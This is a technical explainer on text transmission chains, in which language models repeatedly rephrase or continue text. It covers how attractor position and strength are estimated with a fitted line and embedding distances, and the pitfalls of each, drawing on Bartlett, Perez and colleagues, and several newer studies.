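# Measuring attractor strength and convergence in text transmission chains

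## What is a text transmission chain, and what counts as an attractor?

A text transmission chain is a sequence of texts in which a language model produces each text from the one before it. Someone gives a model a first text, such as a news story, and an instruction such as "rephrase this without changing its meaning". They then give the output to the same model or another one, with the same instruction, and repeat the process. The models' weights stay fixed, unlike in experiments on "model collapse", where each model trains on the output of the last. After dozens of passes, the text may be shorter or blander than the original, and it may have come to resemble texts that began quite differently. An attractor is, roughly, the state that such texts end up in.

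A model's single answers are a poor guide to where its attractor is. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 passes on six models, including Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, two small open models of that period. When told to take inspiration from the received text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B on the first pass, but after nine passes Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

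The design is much older than language models. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described it in his 1932 book *Remembering*, in the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (1995). One person reads a story or looks at a drawing and reproduces it from memory, and the next person does the same with that reproduction. Xu and Griffiths (2010) describe the best-known results in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*. English participants dropped the supernatural details of a Native American folk tale or replaced them with familiar ones, and an owl-like Egyptian hieroglyph became a cat. Bartlett knew that his set-up influenced the results. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, quote him conceding that experimental conditions "very greatly favour abbreviation", and he chose folk stories partly because he expected them to change a lot.

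### A repeated random map

Write text(t) for the text after t steps, where a step is one pass of the text through one model call. The source text is text(0). Then

text(t+1) ~ Model( · | instruction, text(t))

where the tilde means "is a random draw from". A language model does not compute one answer. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), draws one, appends it, and carries on until the text ends. So the same instruction and the same text can lead to many different outputs, and the chain is a rule from texts to probability distributions over texts, applied again and again.

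Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draws are. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), with T the temperature. Take two tokens with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the odds between them are about 2.7 to 1, at T = 0.5 about 7.4 to 1, and as T approaches zero the higher score always wins. At that limit the map is deterministic, hardware quirks aside, and one thing follows from this alone: if texts have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so the chain must at some point return to a text it has already produced, and from then on it goes round in the same loop for ever. (Nothing guarantees that this happens within fifty steps, or within a million.)

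At ordinary temperatures, one run from one source text is weak evidence. A repeat is another run from the same source text with fresh random sampling. Perez and colleagues used 20 source texts with five repeats each, giving 100 chains for each combination of model and instruction. The spread among repeats comes from chance. If results differ more between source texts than among repeats, the starting point still matters. Many papers call a step a "generation" and a repeat a "seed".

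In the basic design, each call receives only the fixed instruction and the previous text. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), a study of how information survives in communication between AI agents, uses this design. Such a chain is a Markov chain, meaning that earlier texts affect the next one only through the current text. If a date is lost at step 3, a later call can restore it only by guessing.

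Working systems often break this condition, for example when agents share a file of notes or a chat window carries all the earlier turns. The current text alone then no longer determines the probabilities for the next one, but the text and the memory together do, so the same mathematics applies if the state includes both. Access to the source text is a more serious problem, because if agents can keep consulting it, chains that start from different sources may remain influenced by them indefinitely.

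### From texts to numbers

Measuring a chain requires a way to compare its texts. A tracked property is a single number computed from each text. Perez and colleagues tracked length in characters, a toxicity score between 0 and 1, a positivity score between −1 and 1, and an index of reading difficulty that roughly estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. Such a number leaves out most of a text's content, so a wedding speech and a vacuum cleaner review can have the same positivity score.

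An embedding keeps more information about a text. A separate model turns the text into a vector, typically a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, scales every vector to length one and follows a chain as a path of points on a sphere. Raw similarity values need some care because embeddings tend to crowd into a narrow cone, which can give even unrelated texts high scores.

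### The simplest model of a chain

Take one tracked property x and suppose that

x(t+1) = c + r·x(t) + noise

where c and r are constants and the noise is fresh at each step, with mean zero and variance σ². Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process.

To find its resting place, leave the noise out and look for the value x* that a step does not change. That value satisfies x* = c + r·x*, so x* = c/(1−r). Subtracting this equation from the model gives

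x(t+1) − x* = r·(x(t) − x*)

so each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by r, and after t steps the distance is r to the power t times what it was. The gap between two chains from different source texts shrinks in the same way, because c cancels when one subtracts one chain from the other. All this needs r to lie between −1 and 1.

With c = 0.2 and r = 0.75, the fixed point is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. Without noise, the chains starting from 0 and from 1 run as follows.

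| Step | From 0 | From 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2000 | 0.9500 | 0.7500 |
| 2 | 0.3500 | 0.9125 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.8844 | 0.4219 |
| 4 | 0.5469 | 0.8633 | 0.3164 |
| 5 | 0.6102 | 0.8475 | 0.2373 |

One chain rises and the other falls, so the gap between them narrows. The slope is the share of the gap that remains, and the attractor's strength is one minus the slope. Here the strength is 0.25 over one step and about 0.76 over five, so a strength value means very little without its number of steps.

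With noise included, the variance across repeats follows V(t+1) = r²·V(t) + σ², where V(t) is the variance at step t. Multiplying a quantity by r multiplies its variance by r², and independent noise adds its own variance, σ². The variance stops changing at V = σ²/(1−r²). For r = 0.75 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the long-run standard deviation is about 0.076, so the chains keep fluctuating around 0.8. At a late step, the chance difference between two chains has a standard deviation of about 0.107. By step 8, the part of the gap that still comes from the source texts (0.75⁸, or 0.100) has fallen below that, so detecting the source's influence from then on takes many repeats.

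When r = 0, the source has no influence after one step. When r is negative, the chain overshoots the fixed point, alternating between values above and below it. When r = 1, nothing pulls the chain back, so its mean shifts by c and its variance grows by σ² at each step.

Xu and Griffiths derived this model from a theory of memory. Suppose a person redrawing a fish from memory draws a weighted average of the width she saw, with weight r, and the width she expects fish to have, with weight 1−r. This gives the equation, whose fixed point is the expected width. The best weight is r = 1/(1 + v/w), where v is the variance of the noise in her perception and w is the variance she expects in fish widths. Noisier perception therefore makes the drawn widths approach the expected width faster.

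They then tested this on two groups of people, who learned to recognise farmed fish with widths averaging 3.66 cm in one group and 4.72 cm in the other. In each group, 120 chains then ran through 18 participants, starting from the same even spread of widths. Reconstructions averaged 4.22 and 4.21 cm for the first participants, and 3.20 and 3.68 cm for the eighteenth. The groups had moved apart in the direction the training predicted, but both ended well below their training averages. A further experiment linked this to a general expectation about fish that people already had. The bias in reconstruction fell by 0.34 cm for each extra centimetre of width, which puts r near 0.66.

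Xu and Griffiths also tested for memory. Given the current width, the correlation between the next width and the previous one was 0.04 in one group and 0.01 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. This was expected, because each participant saw only the last participant's fish. But scores for a property tracked in texts, such as positivity, can have memory even when the chain of texts has none, because the next score depends on the whole current text and not just on its score. The linear model is therefore only a first approximation for texts and can fail.

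### Four findings that people run together

Researchers use "convergence" for at least four findings: the texts change in one direction, a chain stops changing, chains from different sources arrive at similar texts, or the source's content is lost. These often occur together, but each can occur alone.

If the instruction is to add one sentence at the end and leave the rest unchanged, the texts drift by growing steadily and never stop. Two source texts that initially differ in length by 200 words continue to differ by about that much, and both keep all their original words.

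If the instruction is instead to correct the spelling, and the source text has no errors, the chain is at rest from the start. Ten such texts give ten different resting places. Access to the source can also preserve part of the difference between chains. If we add a term 0.25·x(0) to the linear model, with c = 0.2 and r = 0.5, a chain that starts at 0 settles at 0.4 and a chain that starts at 1 settles at 0.9, so half of the original gap remains permanently, apart from noise.

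For chains that meet and do nothing else, take two memos with the same facts, one solemn and one jokey, and an instruction to retell the memo with every fact intact in a tone picked at random. One step later nobody could tell from the tone which memo a text came from. Yet the tone goes on jumping about without any trend, and the facts survive. Some movement has to happen for chains to meet, of course, but here it is over in one step and the two memos move in opposite directions. (This works because the memos share their facts. When whole texts meet, rather than one property of them, whatever told the sources apart is gone.)

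A chain can lose content without converging. Suppose each step replaces every name and figure in the text with a different one. An invoice loses its content at the first step, but the chain never settles or moves in any particular direction. A chain that starts with an invoice keeps producing invoices, and one that starts with a love letter keeps producing love letters.

Real chains mix these patterns. Perez and colleagues found that, under the instruction to rephrase, toxicity quickly collapsed to a narrow peak near zero, while the spread of positivity stayed close to that of the source texts. The texts had therefore converged in toxicity but not obviously in positivity. Each chain may have kept its own level of positivity, or some may have risen while others fell, leaving the overall spread much the same.

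A study's exclusion rules can also guarantee that its chains appear to converge. In a second experiment by Xu and Griffiths, 46 people each produced three chains, starting from a narrow, a medium and a wide fish, and the researchers excluded anyone whose outer chains failed to cross the middle one. This rule is sensible for finding where chains settle, but the 40 people who remained are not evidence that chains meet, because they were selected for having chains that did.

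### What "attractor" can mean

For text chains, it is useful to define an attractor as a value, text, cycle or region that chains from different source texts move toward and then stay near. Drift alone does not qualify, and neither does a lack of movement.

In the simplest case the attractor is a fixed point, like 0.8 above. Perez and colleagues use this sense, fitting a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its value in the source text and taking the line's fixed point as the attractor. They found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property they tried, but strength is continuous and their method counts even very weak attractors.

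A cycle is a set of texts that a chain repeats in the same order, such as two wordings of a sentence that each lead to the other. Tacheny defines an oscillatory regime of this sort but did not observe it in any experiment.

An attractor can also be a region, which suits texts better than a point does, because a model may keep rewording the same thing indefinitely. Tacheny looks for a run of consecutive texts whose embeddings stay close to one another and to their common centre, and calls that centre the attractor. But a single chain can meet this definition without showing any pull. For example, the spelling corrector that returns its source unchanged has an attractor at its source. Showing pull requires a second source text whose chain ends in the same region.

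Finally, an attractor can be a peak of the long-run distribution, a value where texts cluster once the source no longer affects them. Texts from two of the models Perez and colleagues tested, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, ended with two peaks in positivity. A straight line has only one fixed point, which can fall between two peaks, at a value few texts have.

The term "attractor" comes from cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber developed to explain why stories and customs stay recognisable although people seldom copy them exactly. *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (Sperber, 1996) contrasts the theory with the selectionist models of Richard Dawkins and others, and gives psychological mechanisms a greater role. Random copying errors would pile up, but *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) argues that people often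 change different inputs in similar ways, as when students silently correct a lecturer's spelling mistake in their notes, and that this can keep a form stable even when copying is inaccurate.

The worked example is the word "data" entering English with two pronunciations, "dar-ta" and "day-ta". In the model, each use of either form prompts 5 further uses of itself. Each "dar-ta" also prompts 4 uses of "day-ta", which fits English better, while each "day-ta" prompts only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". Starting from almost no "day-ta", the population settles after 40 steps at 86% "day-ta" and 14% "dar-ta", so the favoured form becomes more common but doesn't fully replace the other.

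Sperber calls an attractor a statistical construct that "does not physically 'attract' anything" (quoted in Buskell, 2017, *What are cultural attractors?*). Saying that a model's chains have an attractor at short, cheerful texts therefore describes a pattern but doesn't explain what causes it.

Iterated learning, a rival tradition, includes a cause in its account of attractors. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes the tradition's central theorem, that chains of ideal Bayesian learners converge to the learners' prior expectations. It also describes an experiment in which people learning a relation between two quantities arrived at a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever data the chain began with. The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Meylan, Nair and Griffiths (2021), who ran a game of telephone with spoken sentences in *Evaluating Models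 of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction*, note that it also needs enough steps. Perez and colleagues do not assume that language models have priors in the way people do, and define the attractor using only the sequence of values. That seems safer, though it doesn't explain why the attractor exists.

Even within cultural attraction theory, the meaning of "attractor" is unsettled. Buskell finds it used for a patterned way of transforming things, for clustering around a point, for a variant that grows more frequent, and for an equilibrium. He distinguishes these senses using a model from Claidière and Sperber's *The role of attraction in cultural evolution* (2007). In the model, people smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day, and each new cohort learns the habit from members of the last, with a bias toward 5 and toward 25. When learners choose whom to learn from at random, the population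 ends up clustered around 5 and 25. When they strongly prefer to learn from people who smoke 10, it clusters around 10, although the learning bias has not changed.

This complication arises when agents choose which messages to pass on. Texts can then cluster around a form because agents prefer to forward it, even though no model's rewriting favours it. The complication does not arise in a single-file chain, where each call has exactly one text to work from.

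## How are an attractor's position and strength estimated?

For single-file chains and one tracked property, the attractor's position and strength can both be estimated by fitting a straight line to the property's starting and final values across chains. Perez and colleagues presented this method in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The method is easy to apply, but it is also easy to read too much into the result, because the formula gives an answer for almost any data.

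### The estimator

Run chains of n steps from many source texts, and score the source text and the final text of each chain. Then fit a line by least squares:

x(n) = I + s·x(0)

where I is the intercept and s the slope. If every chain kept its starting value, the points would lie on the diagonal, with I = 0 and s = 1. If all chains ended near the same value wherever they began, the line would be flat.

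If we treat the n steps as one step of the linear model, the attractor's position is I/(1−s), where I is the fitted line's intercept and s is its slope. This is the fixed point, where the line crosses the diagonal. Applying the line repeatedly moves values toward it if s is between −1 and 1. The attractor's strength over n steps is 1−s.

Suppose chains of 50 steps give I = 0.48 and s = 0.4. The position is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8 and the strength is 0.6. A chain that starts at 0 ends at 0.48 on average, and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.88. Another 50 steps should bring them to about 0.67 and 0.83.

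If the linear model holds at every step, s is the one-step slope raised to the power of 50, so the one-step slope is about 0.982. Over 10 steps, the slope is then 0.83. The same chains therefore have a strength of 0.6 if the experimenter stops them after 50 steps but only 0.17 after 10, while their position is 0.8 in both cases.

A negative slope means that sources with high scores end low and sources with low scores end high. With s = −0.2, the formula gives a strength of 1.2, which is outside the 0 to 1 scale defined by Perez and colleagues. In that case, 80% of the gap has gone and the remaining 20% has changed sign. A linear chain cannot produce a negative slope at step 50, because that slope is the single-step slope raised to the 50th power, and an even power cannot be negative. So a slightly negative slope at step 50 probably means that the true slope is near zero, and a clearly negative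 one means that the linear model is wrong.

A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, which gives another way to write the position:

position = mean source value + (mean change ÷ strength)

Dividing by the strength makes a weak attractor's position hard to estimate, even when it is fairly clear that the texts are moving up. In the example above, suppose the source texts average 0.2. After 10 steps the mean has risen by about 0.1. Dividing that rise by the true strength of 0.17 and adding the result to 0.2 puts the position near 0.8. But sampling error could give a strength of 0.25, which puts the position at 0.6, or 0.10, which puts it at 1.2, above the maximum possible score of 1.

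### The experiment

The 20 source texts were five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments. Perez and colleagues chose abstracts that vary widely in difficulty, comments that vary widely in toxicity, and news articles that vary widely in positivity and length. This gives each property a wide spread of starting values but also ties properties to genres. Abstracts and news articles are presumably almost free of toxicity, so the toxicity slope must depend heavily on a few rude comments.

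The experiment used six models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B from Mistral. All date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind current models. In separate chains, each model was told to rephrase the text without modifying its meaning, to create a new text by taking inspiration from it, or to continue it. Each chain ran for 50 steps at a temperature of 0.8, with five repeats per source text, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts. Fitting one line for each combination of model, instruction and property gives 72 lines across the four properties, each fitted to 100 points.

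One source text is an angry comment in which a Vietnam veteran tells someone they are no friend of his. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times in succession, it was a short note ending the friendship. It became a homily on authentic relationships when the instruction was to take inspiration from the text, and a tribute to a dead friend when the instruction was to continue it.

Before fitting any lines, the researchers checked whether steps after the first changed the texts' properties further. For each later step, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the 100 values of a property with the 100 values at step 1. The test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and computes how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. In most cases the p-values fell toward zero as the chains went on, more often for "continue" and "take inspiration" than for "rephrase".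 The researchers did not correct for running 49 tests on each combination, arguing that they relied on the trend rather than on any single p-value.

Falling p-values alone are not evidence of attractors, because texts that grow by a sentence at every step would produce them too. The test can also miss large changes, because the overall distribution could stay the same if cheerful source texts became gloomy and gloomy ones became cheerful.

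### Effects on strength and position

To compare the 72 attractors, Perez and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which an attractor's strength is the sum of the effects of the instruction, the language model and the property, plus noise.

| Stronger attractor | Weaker attractor | Difference in strength (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Rephrase | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| Continue | Take inspiration | 0.08 to 0.28 |
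| Take inspiration | Rephrase | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Toxicity | Positivity | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Difficulty | 0.13 to 0.36 |
| Toxicity | Length | 0.24 to 0.47 |

Positivity, difficulty and length did not differ reliably from one another. Among the language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-70B had weaker attractors than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B.

The researchers explain the instruction's effect by arguing that freer tasks produce stronger attraction. But "continue" and "rephrase" differ in more than freedom, since a continuation is a different text from the outset. A follow-up on Llama3-8B is better evidence because it kept the instruction to take inspiration and varied only the amount of change allowed, from "very minor" through "moderate" to "radical". Strength rose with the permitted change for every property except length. The researchers suggest that a model interprets "radical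 changes" as changes to content, which seems right. This means that an instruction's effect depends on the property, which their additive model cannot represent.

Instructions also affected positions. On the positivity scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the attractor was 0.11 to 0.47 higher for "take inspiration" than for "rephrase", and 0.09 to 0.45 higher for "continue" than for "rephrase". Llama3-8B's attractor was less positive than those of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. On the toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the attractor was 0.0009 to 0.0040 higher for "continue" than for "rephrase". This difference is statistically reliable but has no practical importance. The main text also describes significant differences between models in the position for toxicity, but the appendix's intervals for these differences all include zero.

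The study found no differences in attractor position for difficulty or length, but this null result is almost uninformative. Its Bayesian model gave each effect a standard normal prior. Under this prior, two effects differ by less than 2.77 with 95% probability, and the intervals for difficulty and length extend about that far on either side of their centres. The difference in length position between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, for example, has an interval from −1.9 to 3.7 characters. Texts differ in length by hundreds of characters, so this interval mostly reflects the prior, not the data. Rescaling length to a standard deviation of one before fitting the model would have avoided the problem.

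The main estimates held up well in two further checks, though both used only Llama3-8B. One used 100 source texts instead of 20, and all but one of the 24 original position and strength estimates fell inside or very close to the new intervals. The other used five rewordings of each instruction, with similar results. The researchers also varied temperature and fine-tuning, and report that fine-tuning can change an attractor's position and strength. In the linear model, a temperature change that only adds noise widens the spread around both values without changing them.

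They also ran chains that mixed Mistral-7B with Llama3-8B, which allows a test of the linear model itself. Say the two models alternate. Let one have fixed point p and one-step slope a, and the other fixed point q and slope b. After each pass through both, the chain approaches

[b(1−a)·p + (1−b)·q] / (1−ab)

which is a weighted average of p and q if both slopes lie between 0 and 1. A mixed chain should therefore settle between the two models' own attractors. Perez and colleagues found that it often did, but not always. The exceptions could be errors in the estimated positions. They could also mean that one model's texts differ from the other's in ways that the score misses and that affect the next rewrite. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a similar pattern in debates among seven models on 20 controversial topics: each model talking to itself ended in a region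 of its own, and mixed pairs usually ended in between.

### Predicting step 50 from step 10

To validate the estimator, Perez and colleagues fitted lines using only the first 10 steps and compared the predicted attractor positions with the texts at step 50. They judged by eye that the distributions had moved toward these positions. One predicted position lay outside the plotted range.

Agreement in direction is a weak test here. The estimated position equals the mean source value plus the ratio of the mean change to the strength, so it always lies in the direction the average has already moved by step 10. Even if the chains stopped changing at step 10, the distributions at step 50 would still have shifted toward the attractor.

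A sharper test would predict the value at step 50 by applying the ten-step line five times. The forecast is the attractor's position plus s⁵ times the starting distance from it. One could compare its errors, on source texts left out of the fit, with those of a forecast that assumes nothing changes after step 10. The data for this exist, since the companion site of Perez and colleagues lets visitors look up all 50 texts of a chain.

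### Newer models

The closest parallel on a newer model is *Lost Before Translation*, which used Gemini 3.0 Flash, with 100 steps and 100 repeats per source text. One of its experiments used ten short texts that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners and weight, in language ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive. Each call instructed the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. This design separates the tracked property from topic and genre better than a mixture of abstracts, news and insults does.

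On an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10, the range across the ten texts fell from 4.81 points to 0.60, and all ten ended near 4.4. The gap between the more assertive half and the more hedged half fell from 3.06 to 0.25. With two groups, the slope is the final gap divided by the initial gap, or about 0.08, so the strength over 100 steps is about 0.92. If the linear model held throughout, the strength over 50 steps would be about 0.71.

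The most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average, while the most hedged gained 1.70. *Lost Before Translation* interprets this asymmetry as an implicit norm against overclaiming, but the attractor's position could also explain it, without a stronger pull on one side. Starting scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2, so the most assertive text began 2.8 points from the attractor at 4.4, and the most hedged began only 2.0 points away. If the pull is proportional to distance, the most assertive text should move 1.4 times as far as the most hedged, which is close to the ratio of 1.3 between the reported averages.

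A straight line fits much worse in another of the study's experiments. Five social media posts announced the same change of job and city, each with more emotion than the last, and a language model rated their intensity from 1 to 7.

| Source post | Mean rating at start | Mean rating at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
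| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

A line through these five pairs has a slope of 0.46 and an intercept of 0.29, which gives a strength of 0.54 and, by coincidence, a position of 0.54 as well. That position is impossible because the scale starts at 1. Too few repeats cannot be the explanation, since the averages come from 500 chains. The high-intensity post ended below both the medium and low ones, so something other than its intensity must have affected where it ended up. The texts clearly became less emotional, but we cannot use this line to estimate where they were heading.

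### Chains that stop early

The slope will almost always fall between 0 and 1, because the line flattens whenever rewriting loses part of what distinguished the source texts or the source scores are noisy. Any line with a slope below 1 also crosses the diagonal. Suppose a model's first rewrite moves each text 40% of the way toward 0.5 and later rewrites change nothing. The fit gives a position of 0.5 and a strength of 0.4 after 50 steps or 5,000, even though no chain will reach 0.5 unless it started there.

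Something like this happens with current models when the task is narrow. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine learning conference abstracts ten times each, with instructions to improve the writing and keep all technical content. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 steps on average. The mean edit distance, as a share of text length, fell from 5.9% at the first step to 0.03% at the last. This shows that the chains stopped changing, not that they approached one another. If a line fitted to the abstracts' positivity scores had a slope of 0.9, the formula would give an attractor position, but further steps would not bring the texts closer to it.

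Not all chains stop changing. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that repeated rephrasing or round-trip translation sometimes settled into a small recurring set of sentences and sometimes kept producing new ones. Iterating a fitted line assumes that the next n steps will behave like the last n, and this assumption needs checking.

Fitting the line at several chain lengths is one check on the linear model. If the model holds and the slope is 0.4 at step 50, the slope should be about 0.63 at step 25 and 0.16 at step 100. If the chains have stopped changing by step 25, it will be 0.4 at all three steps.

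A per-step regression gives more detail by regressing each text's score on the score of the text just before it, with a separate intercept for each source text. If the one-step slope is 0.8, a single linear process would shrink any initial difference to about a hundred-thousandth of its size over 50 steps. If the slope from source to step 50 is nevertheless 0.4, the chains must be returning to different levels. This is quite plausible for "rephrase", since an obituary will presumably stay sadder than a wedding speech however often a model rewords both. The chains would then have many resting levels, and a single attractor of strength 0.6 would describe them badly.

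### Two peaks, cycles and jumps

When texts end in two peaks, as the Llama3 texts did in positivity, the formula's estimates depend on how the chains divide between the peaks. Suppose source texts are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and every chain ends at −0.8 or 0.8, whichever has the same sign as its source text. The least-squares slope is then 1.2, so by the estimator's rule there is no attractor. If a quarter of the chains, chosen by chance, end at the opposite peak instead, the slope drops to 0.6, and the formula gives one attractor with a strength of 0.4 at position 0, where no chain ends. If chance alone decides where each chain ends, the strength rises to its maximum of 1, and the position is still 0.

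Fitting sources below and above zero separately helps when the source determines where a chain ends up. The fits then give the correct positions, −0.8 and 0.8. But when a quarter of the chains cross zero, the fits give −0.4 and 0.4, and again no text has either value. In that case it is better to plot the final scores for each starting region and count how many chains reach each peak.

A curved fit has the same weakness, because it also follows averages. When the source text determines where a chain goes, however, a curve can cross the diagonal several times. Chains move toward crossings where the curve rises less steeply than the diagonal and away from those where it rises more steeply. Twenty source texts provide only twenty values along the horizontal axis, which are few for fitting a curve.

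Cycles cause a different error. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, modify small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They ran each chain for 300 steps and accepted every valid change. In 87% of chains, more than 93% of the changes led to a program structure that the chain had already visited, mostly through short cycles or changes that left the structure the same. The traditional method, replacing a random part of the program, showed no comparable convergence. Gurkan and colleagues also describe earlier research in which repeatedly paraphrasing ordinary text often ended in two-step cycles.

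If all chains alternate together between scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the estimated position depends on whether the experiment stops at an even or an odd step. Fitting the line at two neighbouring steps reveals this. If half the chains are at 0.2 while the others are at 0.9, both fits give a position between the two, and the cycle is visible only when the chains are examined individually.

Some Mistral-7B chains changed abruptly under the instruction to continue. In one chain of texts about making the board game xiangqi accessible to disabled players, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step. By step 45, the text consisted of hashtags with brief descriptions. In other chains from the same source text, the length also shot up and sometimes fell back to its earlier level. Perez and colleagues removed hashtags before their main analysis so that a few outliers would not dominate,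 and they discuss the behaviour separately. That is reasonable, but it means the fitted line for length describes the cleaned texts rather than the texts with hashtags that such a chain produces in practice.

### The remaining spread

Strength measures how far the differences between source texts have shrunk. It does not measure how similar the final texts are. For a least-squares line,

variance of final values = s² · variance of source values + residual variance

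If the source scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the slope is 0.4, the source texts contribute a standard deviation of 0.12 to the final scores. With a residual standard deviation of 0.02, the final scores have a total standard deviation of about 0.12, and most of them lie close to the line. With a residual standard deviation of 0.25, the total is about 0.28, almost as large as the 0.3 of the source scores. The attractor's position and strength are the same in both cases, even though the spread differs. Perez and colleagues therefore relied on the residual part being small, or at least similar across conditions, when they judged that the spread at step 50 reflected the predicted strength.

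Wu and colleagues separate the speed of change from the remaining fluctuation. They model the average edit size at step t as

A·exp(−k·t) + c

where k is the speed at which edits shrink and c is the level at which they stop shrinking. At GPT-5.5's default temperature, k was 0.92, so the part of the edit above the floor fell by about 60% per step, and c was 0.007, or 0.7% of the text. The curve fits closely, though three free parameters and only ten averages make a close fit easy to get.

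The fluctuation persists even in texts that appear to have settled. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at least once within ten steps, but only 56% did so at the last step. For a tracked property, the residual standard deviation plays a similar role to c, and reporting it requires no extra experiment because the fit that gives position and strength already produces it.

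## How do embeddings show that a chain is converging, cycling or wandering?

Embeddings let researchers compare whole texts, not just one property. Because embeddings offer no single axis along which to fit a line, researchers measure the distances between them, and the same chain can look settled or still changing depending on which texts they compare.

### Distances within and between chains

Write e(t) for the embedding of the text at step t, scaled to length one. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus their cosine similarity. Three comparisons matter most:

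step distance = 1 − cos(e(t), e(t−1))

source distance = 1 − cos(e(t), e(0))

between-chain distance = average of 1 − cos(e_i(t), e_j(t)) over all pairs of chains i and j

A fourth measure, the spread, describes a whole set of texts. The centre of the set is the average of the texts' embeddings, rescaled to length one. The spread is the mean cosine distance from the texts to this centre, which equals 1 − R, where R is the length of the average before rescaling. If the texts are successive steps of one chain, a small spread means that the chain is staying close to the centre. If they come from many chains at the same step, the spread carries the same information as the between-chain distance.

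Three hypothetical chains illustrate how one distance can mislead. Their embeddings have only two dimensions, so an angle describes each text. Chain A starts at 0° and moves to 20°, 30°, 35° and 37.5°. Chain B makes the same moves from 90°, ending at 127.5°. Chain C starts at 80° and moves by the same amounts in the opposite direction, ending at 42.5°.

| Step | Step distance (each chain) | Source distance (each chain) | A to B | A to C |
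|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 0.826 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 1 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.134 | 1 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.181 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.207 | 1 | 0.004 |

All three chains have the same step distances and source distances. After four steps, A and C have almost met, while A and B are as far apart as when they began. The shrinking step distances show that all three chains are converging in the sense of slowing down, but not whether they are approaching each other.

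A chain can also move far from its source when each step distance is small. A step distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8°. Ten such steps in the same direction add up to 81° and a source distance of 0.85, which is close to that of an unrelated text. In a space with many dimensions, ten steps of the same size in random directions give a source distance of only about 0.10.

For the chains in the A-to-C column, the angle halves at every step, but the cosine distance falls to about a quarter of its previous value because, for small angles, it is proportional to the square of the angle. A slope of 0.5 per step for angles is therefore a slope of about 0.25 for cosine distances, so the same attractor looks stronger when its strength is computed from cosine distances than from angles.

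### Why raw similarities bunch at high values

The narrow cone into which embeddings crowd means that they share a large common component. Suppose that this component makes up 60% of every vector's squared length, and that only the remaining 40% differs from text to text. Then

cosine similarity = 0.6 + 0.4 × (similarity of the parts that differ)

and two texts with nothing in common still score 0.6. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 looks minor, but the similarity of the parts that differ has dropped from 0.875 to 0.625.

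Tacheny corrects for this with human ratings. People rate pairs of sentences for similarity, and isotonic regression finds the best-fitting function from raw cosine to rating that never decreases. Distances on the resulting scale reflect human judgments of similarity, unlike raw cosines. For example, with the embedding model Tacheny used, 95% of the pairs that people considered highly similar score above roughly 0.65.

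Tacheny also reports a rank correlation of about 0.86 between calibrated similarity and human judgments. That figure mostly reflects the quality of the embedding model, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the pairs. A calibration function that never decreases preserves that order, except where it is flat and creates ties.

The same property underlies Tacheny's argument that the findings would hold under raw cosine similarity too. This is right for a single comparison with a threshold, provided that one converts the threshold as well. Keeping a threshold of 0.8 while switching to raw cosines would let through many pairs that people consider different. Averages of similarities don't carry over either. And because the ratings concern sentence pairs, the calibrated scale may not suit longer texts. (No calibration of this kind makes a similarity score sensitive to a wrong date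 or dose, which is a problem for measuring lost content.)

Subtracting the average embedding is a correction that takes less work. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* does this separately for each debate topic because it studies whether models have characteristic ways of debating. Subtracting each topic's average removes too much for measuring convergence, since chains that stay on their own topics but adopt the same manner would appear to converge.

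### Clusters of successive texts

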